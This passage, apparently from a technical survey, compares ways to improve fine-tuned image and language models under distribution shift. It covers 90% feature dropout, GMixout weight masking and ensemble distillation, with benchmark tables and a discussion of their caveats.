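Zhang and Bottou try to make a single fine-tuning run use redundant features by applying dropout at a much higher rate than usual. At each step, their method sets each feature in the last representation to zero with probability 0.9 and multiplies the remaining features by 10 to compensate. After training, the network uses all its features.

A 90% dropout rate counters gradient starvation. In a picture of a bird, when the feature for the bird's shape is present, dropout still removes the feature for the background nine times out of ten, so the gradient continues to increase the shape's weight.

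Zhang and Bottou tested this on four image collections, each with four parts that contain the same classes in different styles or settings. They fine-tuned on three parts and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. The last column gives the average for a large vision transformer, and the others are for ResNet-50. The ensemble and the weight average across runs combine networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with six settings of the learning rate and weight decay.

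| Method | VLCS | Office-Home | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average | Transformer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.3 | 71.4 | 87.3 | 51.0 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Weight average across runs | 78.8 | 71.3 | 87.0 | 52.0 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Ensemble across runs | 79.1 | 71.3 | 87.1 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Ensemble of snapshots from one run | 79.6 | 72.3 | 87.3 | 52.3 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
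| 90% dropout | 80.1 | 73.6 | 88.5 | 53.9 | 74.0 | 71.4 |

The ensemble across runs barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning with ResNet-50, and not at all with the transformer. A difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. Dropout gained 2.0 points with ResNet-50 and 0.9 with the transformer. For ResNet-50, even dropout's weaker settings generally beat the other methods' better ones. Combining several networks fine-tuned with dropout raised the average only from 74.0% to 74.6%.

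ResNet-50 averaged 73.3% with a conventional dropout rate of 50%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require the extreme rate.

Very large dropout works only if the network already has useful features. Fine-tuning on these small datasets (roughly 10,000 to 25,000 images) changes the weights little and mostly adjusts how the network uses existing features. ResNets and transformers add each block's output to a running total, so features from inner layers remain available near the output. Dropout can spread the network's reliance across these features, but learning new ones is much harder when nine-tenths of the representation is missing at every step. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 on VLCS from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% hurt accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data.

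Dropout also helped more with better pretraining. With a ResNet-50 pretrained using simpler image distortions, dropout raised the result only from 70.0% to 70.6%, still below the 72.0% that the better pretrained network reached without dropout.

It is still uncertain whether dropout produces a richer representation, because these tests kept the classes the same. Kornblith and colleagues found that dropout during pretraining made frozen features transfer worse to most new tasks. One could fine-tune networks with and without dropout, then fit new output layers for unfamiliar classes. This would show whether dropout preserves more features or only makes the network rely more evenly on those useful for the current classes.

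### Masking weights instead of features

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose GMixout, which masks weights. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random tenth of the weights and train only those for a fixed number of steps, such as 100.
2. Average the result with the weights from before these steps.
3. Choose a new random tenth and repeat.

Each round resembles training a slightly different member of an ensemble, and the averaging merges them into one network. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared this method with other ways of fine-tuning a medium-sized CLIP network. LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, and SoMA, a method from 2025, trains only the weaker directions within each matrix. The table shows results on shifted data. Scores for DomainNet and the ImageNet variants are percent accuracy. The score for iWildCam, a set of photographs of wild animals from new locations, gives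 every species equal weight.

| Method | DomainNet | iWildCam | ImageNet variants | Operations per step (trillions) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.1 | 12.7 | 59.1 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Soup of five networks | 65.0 | 37.6 | 60.0 | 8.5 | 16.0 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 35.9 | 59.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| SoMA | 71.2 | 36.2 | – | – | – |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 38.4 | 60.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

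GMixout did better than the soup on all three and needed about an eighth of the computation. But it runs less efficiently on the hardware, so each step took 123 milliseconds, compared with 70 for full fine-tuning. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues removed the masks but kept the repeated averaging, the accuracy of a network trained on sketches fell from 75.3% to 68.3% on the other styles.

The main comparison leaves out WiSE-FT, which may be stronger than GMixout on variants of ImageNet. Lin and colleagues list WiSE-FT results that average 64.4% on the same four variants with the same kind of CLIP network, 3.7 points higher than GMixout. WiSE-FT's accuracy on ImageNet itself was 1.1 points lower than GMixout's. The two sets of results come from different fine-tuning setups, but CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning was nearly the same in both, so the difference is probably real.

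### Training one network to imitate several

Weight averaging can't merge networks trained from different initial weights, but distillation can. It trains a new network, the student, to imitate others, the teachers. The team behind *Pre-training under infinite compute* distilled its ensemble of eight language models, each with 300 million weights, into one model of that size:

1. Generate new text with the ensemble.
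2. Mix this with the original 200 million tokens of web text.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the mixture.

The student reached a loss of 3.36 on held-out web text, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the student's size. It therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Running the student takes no more compute than running one member of the ensemble, but developers must first train all eight teachers and generate text with them.

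Most of this gain may not require an ensemble. When the team used one model of 300 million weights to teach a new model of the same size, the student's loss fell to about 3.43. That is around two-thirds of the improvement from distilling the eight-model ensemble, and it required two training runs and the generated text. The extra text may also help when real text is scarce. These losses don't measure how much of the ensemble's performance under distribution shift the student keeps.

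Zhang and Bottou tested this more directly with their tumour classifiers for Camelyon17. They trained one network to reproduce the outputs of several others, with a separate output layer for each. The table gives percent accuracy at the new hospital, where one ordinary network averaged 66.6%.

| Number of networks | Concatenated | Distilled into one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.3 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 69.9 |
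| 20 | 76.5 | 73.2 |

The distilled networks kept almost none of the gain from two teachers and about two-thirds of the gain from twenty. The results for two and five teachers varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so these shares are rough.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap, because Bonsai's distilled network is also of ordinary size and reached 78.2%. The teachers' outputs may instead be too similar. Networks that differ only in their seed probably give similar outputs on most images from the training hospitals, so a student can match them all without learning every feature they use. Bonsai trains its second network to correct the first one's mistakes, which makes the two networks' outputs differ even on the training images. Distilling the seed networks on unlabelled images from additional hospitals would test this explanation, since their outputs should differ more on those images.
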